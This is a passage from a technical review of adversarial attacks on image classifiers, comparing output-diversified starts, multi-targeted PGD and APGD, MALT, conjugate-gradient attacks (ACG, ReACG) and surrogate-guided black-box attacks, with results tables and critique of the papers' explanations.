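ODI has not become a standard test. The main re-tests date from 2020 to 2022, and newer ones seem rare. Evaluators still rely on AutoAttack, which doesn't include ODI. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* presents a defence with random internal states and uses AutoAttack's version for randomized models as its main test. Its other tests are PGD, Square Attack, attacks transferred from another model, and Gaussian noise.

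The more general idea of varied starts is still in use, including in attacks with much less access to the model. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a targeted attack that sees only the predicted label and uses reference images from the target class to choose its initial directions. These directions were more varied than those of RayS, an older attack, and led to a first success more often and with fewer queries. But the reference images also give GuidedRay information about the target class that RayS doesn't use, which could explain the improvement even if diversity didn't help. GuidedRay also diversifies search directions rather than the model's outputs, so the result provides little evidence about ODI.

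## Is it enough to aim at each wrong class in turn?

ODI draws its directions at random because the attacker doesn't know which ones lead to an error. But every error means that a particular wrong class scores higher than the true class, so the attacker could also try the wrong classes one at a time. In the toy cat classifier, PGD got stuck because the margin loss directed it toward dog. A second run aimed at fox would have found the error.

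Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, turned this idea into an attack named MultiTargeted. It is PGD with a different loss at each restart. When a restart aims at wrong class t, the loss is

L = z_t − z_y

where y is the true class. The next restart aims at the next wrong class, and the list repeats if restarts remain. The attack counts any wrong label as a success, whichever class the run aimed at.

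When the target is fox, the gradient of this loss is (−6, −7), so PGD darkens both pixels and reaches the fox error in two steps. The run that targets dog still ends in the same dead end as before. Together, the two targeted runs always find the error, while two uniformly random starts with the margin loss find it about 59% of the time.

### Fixed and random directions

The MultiTargeted loss is a weighted sum of the logits, like the one ODS uses, but its weights are fixed. In the order cat, dog, fox, the weights are (−1, 1, 0) for the dog run and (−1, 0, 1) for the fox run, while ODS would draw all three at random. MultiTargeted also keeps its weights for the whole run, whereas ODI uses its random weights for two steps and then switches to the margin loss.

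Random ODS directions are more diverse than targeted directions, as measured by the angles between them in logit space. Any two targeted directions are 60° apart, because both lower the true-class logit. Two ODS directions are at right angles on average, and half of all ODS directions raise the true-class logit.

ODS directions are also less focused than targeted ones. The cosine of the angle between an ODS direction and a given targeted direction is typically about 0.3 in absolute value with ten classes, but only 0.03 with ImageNet's 1,000. An ODS step on ImageNet therefore pushes weakly toward hundreds of classes at once.

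### When a single loss fails

Gowal and colleagues explain the weakness of the margin loss with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. At the left end of the allowed range, one wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. The other wrong class never does, but it has the higher logit of the two wrong classes on the right half, so PGD started there moves right and fails. PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time, and MultiTargeted always succeeds. In a more extreme version, few starting points lead to the error, and PGD with two random starts succeeds only 25% of the time.

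They repeated the experiment on a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two restarts, PGD succeeded in 96.16% of the cases where an error existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer wrong classes were reachable. Since good classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, the margin loss may miss the most errors on the models that are hardest to fool.

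If a classifier is linear inside the ball, its margin loss can still have several peaks there, but each difference z_t − z_y is linear and has no false peaks. Gowal and colleagues used this to prove that MultiTargeted finds the worst-case point for such a classifier with one restart per wrong class. PGD with the margin loss or cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because its result depends on where it starts.

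The proof doesn't cover non-linear classifiers, where a run aimed at one class can miss it while a run aimed at another class reaches it. Suppose the toy fox logit has both of the bends described earlier, one that creates an error when both pixels are brighter and one that removes the error when both are darker. From the original picture, the run aimed at fox still darkens the pixels and gets stuck. The run aimed at dog brightens them and reaches the new error, where the classifier outputs fox.

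Another remedy is to change the loss during a run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some models. Using both losses in one run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average.

### Results for MultiTargeted

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with a tuned PGD attack. In the first two columns of results, each attack had 180,000 gradient steps per image.

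| Model | PGD | MultiTargeted | MultiTargeted, nine times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | – |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | – |
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| MNIST, their own | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| MNIST, their own, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

(The 44.03% that Tashiro and colleagues used for comparison with tuned ODI comes from a combined attack, which adds margin-loss runs to MultiTargeted.)

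MultiTargeted was stronger on the CIFAR-10 models but weaker on the two larger MNIST models. Gowal and colleagues attributed this to differences in how linear the models were. To measure linearity, they computed the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points in the ball around each of ten test images and checked how far the gradients shared a few directions. The smaller MNIST model was more linear than the two larger ones, and the CIFAR-10 models tended to be more linear than the MNIST models.

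This measurement also counts against Tashiro and colleagues' explanation for ODI's small gain on MNIST. They assumed that the CIFAR-10 model was more non-linear than the MNIST model. Both groups attacked models by Madry and colleagues, and the measurement suggests that the MNIST model is the more non-linear one, possibly because its perturbation ball is much larger.

With equal computation, aiming at only the two highest-scoring wrong classes beat PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models. Extra restarts barely helped PGD on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a network with "denoising" blocks appeared more robust than a standard one under PGD, but the two appeared about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggested that the denoising network had fewer reachable classes, which would make PGD miss more of that network's errors.

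### Targeted APGD

AutoAttack applies the same idea with a targeted version of the DLR loss:

L = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

Here z_π1, z_π3 and z_π4 are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. If the logits are (5, 4, 2, 1), with the true class first and the third class as the target, the loss is −3/3.5, or about −0.86.

The untargeted DLR loss divides by z_π1 − z_π3 instead. With this target, that denominator would make the loss −3/3 = −1. The loss would stay at −1 as long as the target remained in third place, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein changed the denominator to avoid this.

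The denominator also makes the direction in logit space vary somewhat. When the target logit is far below the true-class logit, the attack also lowers the third- and fourth-largest logits. If the target logit is below the average of those two, raising the true-class logit even increases the loss. As the target logit gets closer to the true-class logit, the direction approaches the one MultiTargeted uses.

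Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted restarts, both using APGD and a DLR loss. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a median difference of about 2.5 points. On nine MNIST models, it was stronger on two, weaker on six and equal on one. The targeted attack had almost twice as many steps, which somewhat favours it and makes its weaker results on MNIST more striking.

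One of the largest differences was on Feature Scattering, the defence that lost 17 points when Tashiro and colleagues replaced random starts with ODI. Its accuracy was 48.96% under untargeted APGD and 37.29% under the targeted version, compared with 39.52% under ODI. Successful ODI starts on this model often raised the true-class logit first. The targeted DLR loss can also reward this when the target's logit is low, so targeted APGD may have benefited from the same kind of move. (It also used 900 steps per image to ODI's 400, with a better step-size rule.)

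It isn't clear that the rescaling in the targeted DLR loss helps. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested seven ways of rescaling the logits on CIFAR-10 and found that the plain difference z_t − z_y worked best. In 20-step PGD attacks on four datasets, aiming this loss at each class separately gave a success rate 1.8 to 2.5 points higher than the margin loss did, for example 51.36% rather than 49.13% on CIFAR-10. But this needs a run for every class, and the margin-loss attack doesn't seem to have had extra restarts to match.

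### How many classes does an attack need to try?

Suppose only one of nine wrong classes is reachable, and any run aimed at it succeeds. If each restart picks a wrong class at random, the chance that twenty restarts include the reachable one is 1 − (8/9)²⁰, or about 91%. Nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always include it. With 999 wrong classes, twenty random picks have only a 2% chance of including it, and trying every class takes 999 runs.

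Aiming at the right class doesn't guarantee success, however. If each run aimed at it has an independent 0.5 chance of succeeding, two rounds of nine targeted runs find the error with a chance of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for twenty runs with randomly chosen targets. Covering every target matters less when each run is unreliable, which may partly explain why MultiTargeted did poorly on MNIST.

Most of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet are poor targets for an attack. A small change to a photograph of a cat may make the classifier label it a fox, but a much larger change may be needed to make it label the cat a bridge. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that some target classes required substantially larger changes than others. Attacks therefore usually target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. AutoAttack targets the top nine, which includes every wrong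 class on CIFAR-10 but under 1% of those on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues try only a few, in order, and stop at the first success. They reported that this saved 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100.

The highest logit doesn't always belong to the easiest target, as the toy classifier shows. Dog is 0.8 below cat and fox is 1.1 below, but the attack can close the gap to fox much faster. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by

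(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖

i.e. the gap between the two logits divided by how fast the best small change closes it. They proved that the class with the lowest value needs the smallest ℓ2 change if the classifier is linear. For the toy picture, the values are 0.18 for dog and 0.12 for fox, so fox comes first. In an ℓ∞ ball, the corresponding speed is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the ratio is then the smallest change per pixel that causes the error. It is 0.133 for dog and 0.085 for fox. With ε = 0.1, only fox is reachable.

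MALT computes this score for the top 100 classes and runs targeted APGD on the best nine. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Across the robust models Melamed and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more.

MALT needs about 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. Both use the same number of passes for targeted APGD, and MALT's new ranking of targets adds 100. MALT needs fewer overall because it drops AutoAttack's other three attacks, which the better choice of targets made unnecessary on these models.

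The choice of target also matters when the attacker can't compute gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested black-box attacks on five ImageNet classifiers and called random targets "catastrophic". Running a short untargeted search and then targeting whichever wrong class was leading was nearly as efficient as knowing the best target in advance. This method was redundant for attacks that used the margin loss, because that loss already pushes up the leading wrong class.

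### Targeted and random starting points compared

Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of direction by replacing ODI with MultiTargeted, which they used only to generate starting points for PGD. The table also includes their results for uniformly random starts.

| Robust accuracy under PGD | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random starts | 90.31% | 46.06% | 43.5% |
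| ODI starts | 90.21% | 44.45% | 42.3% |
| Targeted starts | 89.95% | 44.33% | 42.2% |

Targeted starts were slightly stronger than ODI on all three datasets, by about 26 images out of 10,000 on MNIST, about 12 out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10, and one in 1,000 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ODI achieved over 90% of the improvement that targeted starts did.

Tashiro and colleagues suggested that targeted starts do better because they also begin the attack. A targeted start already raises a wrong class's score and lowers the true one's, while an ODI start may do the opposite, which PGD then has to undo. The step sizes support this. After an ODI start, PGD needs 30 of its 38 remaining steps to cross the ball on MNIST, 8 of 18 on CIFAR-10 and 16 of 48 on ImageNet. A bad start therefore does the most harm on MNIST, where targeted starts had their largest advantage. But twenty restarts also let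 the targeted method try all nine wrong classes at least twice on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so better coverage could also explain the results.

The order reversed for Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on ImageNet. The average smallest change was 2.30 from targeted starts, 1.58 from random starts and 1.32 from ODI starts. Tashiro and colleagues argued that targeted starts don't work as an attack in this setting, so ODI's greater diversity decides the outcome. But a lack of diversity can't easily explain why targeted starts did worse than random ones, because random noise barely changes the outputs.

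A more likely explanation is that the targeted starts kept the attack in the region of a class that wasn't the nearest. These starts could lie up to 5.0 from the original image, much farther than needed to cause an error, so many may already have been deep inside the target class's region. The attack would then shrink the change to the image without leaving that region, even if another class was closer. With ten restarts and 999 wrong classes, the nearest class may never have been a target. On MNIST, where ten restarts cover all nine wrong classes, the results were almost equal, at 2.26 for targeted starts and 2.25 for ODI.

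For PGD, a few well-chosen directions worked at least as well as random ones that spread more widely through logit space. Diversity seems to help mainly by making it likely that some restart heads toward a reachable class, so an attacker who can list the likely classes needs it less. Trying several classes in separate runs may not be essential either, since Al-Najjar and Jelasity's untargeted hybrid came close to targeted APGD in a single run. Random directions are safer when the list of targets is likely to leave out the nearest class, or when the attack can't easily recover from a start aimed at the wrong class.

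## Does changing the wrong class during a single search help?

A targeted attack covers several wrong classes by using a separate run for each. A single run with the margin loss could also cover several, because the loss raises the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest (the CTC), and that class can change during the run. In the 2022 paper that introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), the CTC changed during an APGD run on only 1.36% of the images, so on nearly all images APGD was in effect a targeted attack on the initial CTC. With ACG, the CTC changed on 42.47% of the images.

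### How ACG chooses a direction

ACG adapts the conjugate gradient method, a classical way to optimise a smooth function, which corrects each new gradient for the direction of the previous step. If g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the gradient of the loss at the search point x⁽ᵏ⁾ and s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the search direction, the update is

y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = g⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − g⁽ᵏ⁾

β⁽ᵏ⁾ = −⟨g⁽ᵏ⁾, y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾⟩ / ⟨s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾⟩

s⁽ᵏ⁾ = g⁽ᵏ⁾ + β⁽ᵏ⁾ s⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(s⁽ᵏ⁾) )

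The brackets ⟨a, b⟩ mean the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The vector y is the change in the gradient over the last step, and β sets how much of the previous direction goes into the new one. The first step follows the gradient alone.

This choice of β makes ⟨s⁽ᵏ⁾, y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾⟩ exactly zero. On a quadratic surface, it means that moving along the new direction leaves the slope along the previous step unchanged, so the search doesn't undo what it has just gained. In an attack this holds only roughly, because ACG keeps just the signs of s and then projects the result back into the ball. (In their 2024 follow-up, Yamamura and colleagues print β with an additional minus sign, which would break the property and is probably a typing error.)

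Suppose the toy cat classifier is slightly curved, so that the gradient of the margin loss is (4, 2) at the original picture but (3, 0.5) at the corner where both pixels are brighter by 0.10. PGD brightens both pixels again, and the projection returns it to the corner. For ACG, y is (1, 1.5) and β is −3.75/7, or about −0.54. The new direction is (3, 0.5) − 0.54 · (4, 2), or about (0.86, −0.57), so ACG darkens the second pixel and leaves the corner. Darkening that pixel lowers the loss at first, because its gradient is still positive. ACG can allow this drop because it keeps a record of the best point so far.

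The example works only because of the curvature. The original toy classifier has none, so its gradient stays the same as long as dog leads, which makes y zero and β 0/0. If the program then sets β to zero, ACG takes the same steps as PGD and reaches the same dead end.

When the CTC changes, the formula can also make the search run roughly parallel to the boundary between the old and new wrong classes. Suppose the CTC switches from dog to fox and the Jacobian is about the same at both points. The true-class gradient cancels out of y, which leaves the gradient of the dog logit minus the fox logit. The new direction is at right angles to this gradient, so before ACG takes the signs, moving in that direction keeps the gap between the two logits roughly constant. If the boundary is close, a small deviation can carry the search back across it, so some of ACG's switches may come from following one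 boundary instead of reaching new parts of the ball.

### Why ACG moves further than APGD

APGD also uses its previous step, through its momentum term, but only after taking the signs of the gradient. Momentum smooths the path, but it also shortens the move of any pixel that changes direction. With the initial step size of 2ε, a pixel that reverses at every step moves the full 2ε each time under ACG, while under APGD its moves settle at about 0.86ε.

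The edge of the ball also limits how far a search moves. A pixel already at the edge can't move outward, so a search whose directions stay the same soon stops. With a step of 2ε, every ACG step ends at a corner of the ball, and the distance it covers depends only on how many pixels changed direction. The search point moves half the diameter of the ball if a quarter of the pixels changed direction, and stays where it is if none did. The β term gives ACG more ways to leave a corner because it can reverse a pixel even when the sign of its gradient hasn't changed, as in the curved toy example.

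Yamamura and colleagues say that ACG's search points move more at each step than APGD's, and they suspected that this made ACG's CTC vary more. They tried to test this with their second attack.

### What do the class switches explain?

ACG uses APGD's step-size rule, so comparing the two mostly tests their search directions. With five restarts each, ACG reduced robust accuracy further than APGD on 63 of 64 robust models, though mostly by less than one point. When Croce and Hein switched from untargeted to targeted APGD, robust accuracy fell by a median of about 2.5 points, though this was on older models and with extra steps. ACG doesn't seem to achieve most of the gain that explicitly listing target classes can provide.

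ACG alone broke 0.68% of the images. On 96.14% of these, ACG and APGD finished with different CTCs. Since ACG had succeeded, its final CTC was the class that the classifier wrongly chose, so APGD was pushing toward some other class when it finished.

This counts against the idea that ACG climbs the same peak as APGD but gets closer to the top, because the two attacks would then usually have finished with the same CTC. On these images, the reachable error was mostly in a class that APGD wasn't moving toward, as with dog and fox in the toy example.

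The disagreement is weaker evidence that switching during the search caused the success, because of how the images were selected. Suppose an image has two plausible wrong classes, only one of them reachable, and two attacks each pick one at random and never switch. Whenever only one attack succeeds, their final CTCs differ, so the disagreement is 100% even though neither attack switched. If APGD had pursued a reachable wrong class on an image, it would often have succeeded too, and the image would have dropped out of the sample. The images that only APGD broke would be a useful comparison. If the final CTCs differed just as often there, the disagreement would show that the choice of class matters, but not that ACG's way of changing it is better.

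Most switches also did not help ACG break images that APGD missed. If both percentages refer to the same set of images, ACG alone broke at most 1.6% of the images on which its CTC changed. On the rest, either APGD also succeeded or both attacks failed. A switch can help on the rare image where it leads to a reachable class, yet make no difference on most others.

### Exploring early or late

The 2022 paper also compared the two attacks with the Diversity Index (DI), the group's measure of how little the search points cluster in pixel space. ACG's DI curve was higher than APGD's, but DI also rises with step length, so the difference could partly reflect ACG's longer steps.

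A better test was to change the direction rule partway through a run. On one model, the group used conjugate directions early in the search and ordinary gradient directions afterwards, and the attack succeeded on 55.8% of the images. With the order reversed, the best success rate was 50.85%. Plain APGD reached 49.67%, so conjugate directions added about six points when used early and at most 1.2 points when used late.

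The timing fits the idea that an attack should explore first and refine later. Early on, the step size is large, so a change of direction can carry the search across the ball. Near the end, the steps are small, and an attack gains more by following the direction of steepest ascent. Because the experiment used the same two kinds of direction in both orders, it also shows that the benefit of conjugate directions depends on when the attack uses them.

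But this result comes from a single model, where the gain of six points was far above ACG's typical advantage of less than one. The cause of the gain also can't be identified from success rates, because early conjugate steps simultaneously make the search cover more distance, leave more corners of the ball and change the CTC more often. Isolating the effect of changing classes would require an attack that made equally long early moves without changing the CTC.

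### Rescaling-ACG

In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues tried to increase the variety of CTCs. They hypothesized that a greater distance between consecutive search points would bring more CTCs into the search and thereby strengthen the attack. Their new attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), lengthens the moves by changing the direction and the step size.

The change of direction addresses a weakness in β. Averaged over 10,000 images, its absolute value was below 10 at some steps but reached about 500 at others. For a single pixel i, the new direction is

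sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ + β⁽ᵏ⁾ sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

The gradient can determine the sign only if |gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ / sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾| is greater than |β⁽ᵏ⁾|. This ratio was below 10 for most pixels, so with β near 500 the gradient has almost no influence. The search finds little new, because it repeats its previous direction and stays at the edge of the ball when β is positive and reverses direction when β is negative.

ReACG therefore adds a check at each step:

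1. Compute β as in ACG.
2. Average |gᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ / sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾| over all pixels. If |β| is no larger than this average, leave β alone.
3. Otherwise, rescale the current and previous gradients to length one and compute β again from these.
4. Use the new value if it is smaller in absolute terms.

When both gradients have the same length G, the new value is β/G. With G = 50, for example, a β of 500 falls to 10. The gradient then has an effect again, but s and y are no longer exactly perpendicular, as the definition of the conjugate direction requires.

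With the margin loss, the rescaling makes ReACG sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves β unchanged but divides the rescaled value by ten, so ReACG can take a different path, whereas ACG's path would be the same apart from rounding. The DLR loss avoids this because its gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

ReACG keeps APGD's rule for halving the step size but moves the checkpoints at which the attack may halve it. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint is at iteration 22 for APGD and ACG, while ReACG has checkpoints at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. ReACG therefore keeps the initial step size for almost twice as long and can halve it at most six times instead of eight.

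Yamamura and colleagues chose these checkpoints by automatic search rather than deriving them from the hypothesis. They searched on five CIFAR-10 models for the settings that gave the lowest robust accuracy and the highest average margin loss, so the new schedule was selected for making the attack strong, whatever the reason. If it also produces longer steps and more CTCs, that doesn't show that the CTCs made the attack strong.

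### Results on 30 models

The comparison of APGD, ACG and ReACG used the ten leading RobustBench models for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as ranked in October 2023. None of the five models from the parameter search was among them. Each attack ran once, for 100 steps from the original image. ReACG was the strongest attack on 25 of the 30 models with the margin loss and on 28 with the DLR loss.

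The table gives the median drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ε | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| From APGD to ACG, margin loss | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| From ACG to ReACG, margin loss | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| From ACG to ReACG, DLR loss | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

These differences are small but consistent. With the margin loss, ReACG's median gain over ACG is about eight images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and ten out of 5,000 on ImageNet. ReACG beat ACG on 27 of the 30 models with the margin loss and on 29 with DLR. With random restarts, ReACG still outperformed ACG.

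Yamamura and colleagues saw the larger gains on ImageNet as evidence that output diversity matters, because a model with more classes has more possible CTCs. The two CIFAR datasets are a cleaner test, since they have the same image size and the same ε. Going from 10 classes to 100 barely changed ReACG's advantage over ACG with the margin loss, and raised it by only 0.07 points with DLR. ACG's advantage over APGD grew more, by 0.10 points. ImageNet differs from the CIFAR datasets in image size, ε and the types of network tested, so the number of classes may not be the reason for its larger gains.

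The CTC varied more with ReACG than with ACG. It stayed the same on a smaller share of images, more images had at least three different CTCs (a #CTC above 2), and the highest #CTC on any image was greater. This supports the part of the hypothesis that connects longer steps to more varied CTCs. The link to attack strength is less certain, because the comparison doesn't show whether the images with extra CTCs were the ones that ReACG broke and ACG didn't.

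### Which of the two changes helped?

Rescaling β is a fairer test than tuning the checkpoints, because it follows from the hypothesis and involves no search for the strongest attack. Adding only this rescaling to ACG lowered |β| and made the search points move further. Yamamura and colleagues measured its effect on nine models, the top three for each dataset.

With the margin loss, it made almost no difference on the six CIFAR models, where results ranged from 0.05 points worse to 0.03 points better. On the three ImageNet models it gained 0.08 to 0.10 points, or four to five images. With the DLR loss it helped on all nine models, by 0.01 to 0.30 points. Longer moves can therefore strengthen an attack a little, but the benefit depends on the loss.

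The parameter search also hints that more distance isn't always better. One of the schedules it produced kept the full step size for at least 69% of the run, much longer than ReACG's 43%. Among the six schedules listed, this one gave the weakest attack on three of the five models with the margin loss, but the strongest on three of the five with DLR. If attack strength simply grew with the distance between search points, the schedule with the longest large-step phase should have done well with both losses.

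### Where ReACG does worse

Three of the 30 models come from work by Bai and colleagues, who combine an accurate classifier with a robust one. On their CIFAR-10 model, the order of the attacks reversed. With the margin loss, APGD left 69.42% robust accuracy, ACG left 69.78% and ReACG left 70.10%. Adding either the rescaling or the new checkpoints alone to ACG also weakened it on this model. On one of their CIFAR-100 models, APGD beat ReACG by 0.90 points with the margin loss, more than ReACG beat APGD by with that loss on any CIFAR model in the test.

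ReACG still broke some images in this group that APGD missed. Yamamura and colleagues concluded that running both attacks together would probably work well. Combining them also adds diversity, but through different methods, as in AutoAttack, and doesn't require the CTC to vary within either search.

The length of the run matters too. On typical CIFAR models, ReACG was stronger than ACG in runs of up to about 200 steps, but ACG was stronger in runs of 400 steps or more. On ImageNet, ReACG was stronger at every length tested, up to 1,000 steps. The reversal on CIFAR is hard to explain by a simple link between diversity and strength, because both of ReACG's changes to increase diversity still apply in long runs.

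Possibly, a long ACG run has enough time to explore even with shorter moves, and careful refinement then matters more. The checkpoints lie at fixed fractions of the run, so in a 400-step run ReACG takes at least 172 steps at full size, compared with 88 for ACG. ReACG can also shrink its step only to 1/64 of the initial size, while ACG can go down to 1/256. If so, the best amount of exploration depends on how much computation the attacker has. ReACG's settings would suit short runs, and ImageNet's larger images and longer list of classes might need more exploration than 1,000 steps of ACG provide. No one seems to have tested this by giving ReACG extra step-size halvings at the end of a long run.

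### Combining more kinds of variety

The same group, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), next combined several sources of diversity in one attack. In *Appropriate Balance of Diversification and Intensification Improves Performance and Efficiency*, they found that restarts added only limited variety to a search. They proposed a strategy that uses several search directions and loss functions, then added targeted runs. The combination, Efficient Diversified Attack, outperformed other recent attacks on around 88% of 41 convolutional models and on all ten models in a more advanced set, which included transformers.

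They attributed the result to a balance between finding many local optima and climbing each one quickly. This claim is more cautious than the hypothesis behind ReACG and better fits the reversal in long runs. They also added targeted runs, which implies that variation within an untargeted search hadn't removed the need for a list of targets.

*MOS-Attack* (2025) also combines several losses, but optimises them together over a set of perturbed images. It outperformed attacks that used a single loss. The method also identifies which losses work well together, so that fewer are needed. A varied set of losses may therefore include some that add little.

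Another attack from 2025 moves widely without relying on changes of the CTC. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues start with a short PGD attack, rank the wrong classes by their probability at the resulting point, and target the top few in turn. During each targeted run, they repeatedly let the search leave the perturbation ball, at first by half of ε, then pull it back slightly inside and continue within the normal limit. Only errors inside the original ball count, so the result is a valid attack.

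This lets the search escape a local optimum at the edge of the ball, as ACG's conjugate directions also can. But the loss in each run targets one fixed wrong class. Pan and colleagues' attack outperformed AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with about 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes. They didn't compare it with ACG or ReACG, and its gains combine several changes, including the choice of targets. Still, the result suggests that an attack can search widely and be strong when it changes the wrong class only between runs.

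Other groups seem to have rarely tested ACG and ReACG, and evaluators still tend to choose APGD. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests its models with two versions of APGD and Square Attack. The evaluation leaves out FAB because it is much less effective on these models, and runs 40 attack steps instead of 100 to save computation. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench, a larger difference than the median gain from replacing APGD with ACG on either CIFAR dataset.

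## Does output diversity found on one model help against another?

A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradients and can only send it images and read the results. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and distinguishes targets that return scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, or only the predicted label. Queries can cost money, run into rate limits and raise suspicion, so researchers judge query-based attacks largely by how many queries they need.

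An attacker who sees scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but a single gradient for a 224×224 colour image takes about 150,000 queries. Many attacks therefore test random directions, although most of these barely change the outputs. Tashiro and colleagues replaced the random directions with ODS directions from a surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can compute without querying the target. Their distance measurements on ResNet50 showed that these directions also spread the logits of a model other than the surrogate.

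### Where the directions go

They tested the idea on three existing attacks:

- SimBA sees scores. It takes a small step along one direction, tries the opposite step if the loss doesn't rise, and keeps whichever step helps. The original version takes its directions from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a fixed set of wave patterns also used in image compression.
- RGF (random gradient-free) also sees scores. It takes small test steps in several random directions and combines them into an estimate of the gradient, giving more weight to directions that changed the loss more.
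- The Boundary Attack sees only labels. It starts from an image that the target already gets wrong, often one far from the original, and proposes small random moves that bring it closer. It keeps a move if the label is still wrong.

In each case, ODS changes only the source of the directions. For each new direction, the attacker picks a surrogate and uses it to compute an ODS direction at the current image, with fresh random weights.

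### The 2020 ImageNet results

The main experiments used 300 ImageNet images that the target, a ResNet50, classified correctly. The four surrogates were VGG19, ResNet34, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. Perturbation sizes are measured in ℓ2 distance.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA with DCT directions, mean queries | 909 | 7,114 |
| SimBA with ODS directions, mean queries | 242 | 3,503 |
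| Boundary Attack with random noise, median perturbation after 10,000 queries | 4.30 | 27.05 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS directions, median perturbation after 10,000 queries | 0.57 | 3.76 |

SimBA's success rate was about the same with both kinds of direction, and ODS also halved its median perturbation. The Boundary Attack's gain was larger, more than sevenfold. HopSkipJump, the best of the newer label-only attacks compared, reached 1.79 in untargeted attacks and 18.25 in targeted ones. The gains were similar when Tashiro and colleagues attacked VGG19 with ResNet50 as a surrogate.

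They also compared ODS with Square Attack, the random search attack in AutoAttack. The table shows the mean number of queries, with perturbations limited to 5 in ℓ2 norm and 0.05 in ℓ∞ norm.

| | ℓ2, untargeted | ℓ2, targeted | ℓ∞, untargeted | ℓ∞, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 647 | 11,647 | 60 | 2,317 |
| SimBA with ODS | 237 | 2,843 | – | – |
| RGF with ODS | 144 | 1,285 | 78 | 1,242 |

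ODS had a clear advantage in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞, where Square Attack needed fewer queries for untargeted attacks. For targeted ℓ∞ attacks, RGF with ODS had the lower average query count, but it failed on 2.3% of the images (seven of 300), while Square Attack succeeded on all of them. The averages evidently leave out failed attacks, because seven failures at the limit of 60,000 queries would alone add 1,400 to the mean. Counting each failure as 60,000 queries would raise the ODS average to about 2,600, slightly above Square Attack's.

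The comparison is also uneven, because Square Attack had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave it the same four, first attacking the surrogates, then trying the resulting images on the target and running Square Attack only on those that failed. In the same setup, this combined attack needed 117 queries on average and always succeeded. Much of the benefit of surrogates may therefore be available without diversifying outputs.

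### Which surrogates help?

Untrained networks gave no diversity on the target, so the surrogate must have learned something relevant, but it doesn't need to be trained on the target's classes. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small ResNet18 surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that didn't overlap with those in the attack. With these surrogates, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation after 10,000 queries was 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the usual surrogates and 4.30 for random noise. For SimBA, the unrelated surrogates nearly halved the number of queries in untargeted attacks, from 909 to 491. In targeted attacks, they reduced it only from 7,114 to 6,925, and the success rate was slightly lower.

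Similarity to the target seems to matter too. In untargeted attacks with a single surrogate, SimBA needed 274 queries using ResNet34, which has the same type of architecture as the target, and 660 using VGG19. In targeted attacks, SimBA did worse with VGG19 alone than with DCT directions, which use no surrogate. It needed 9,769 queries rather than 7,114 and succeeded on 88.0% of the images rather than 97.0%, although its successful perturbations were smaller.

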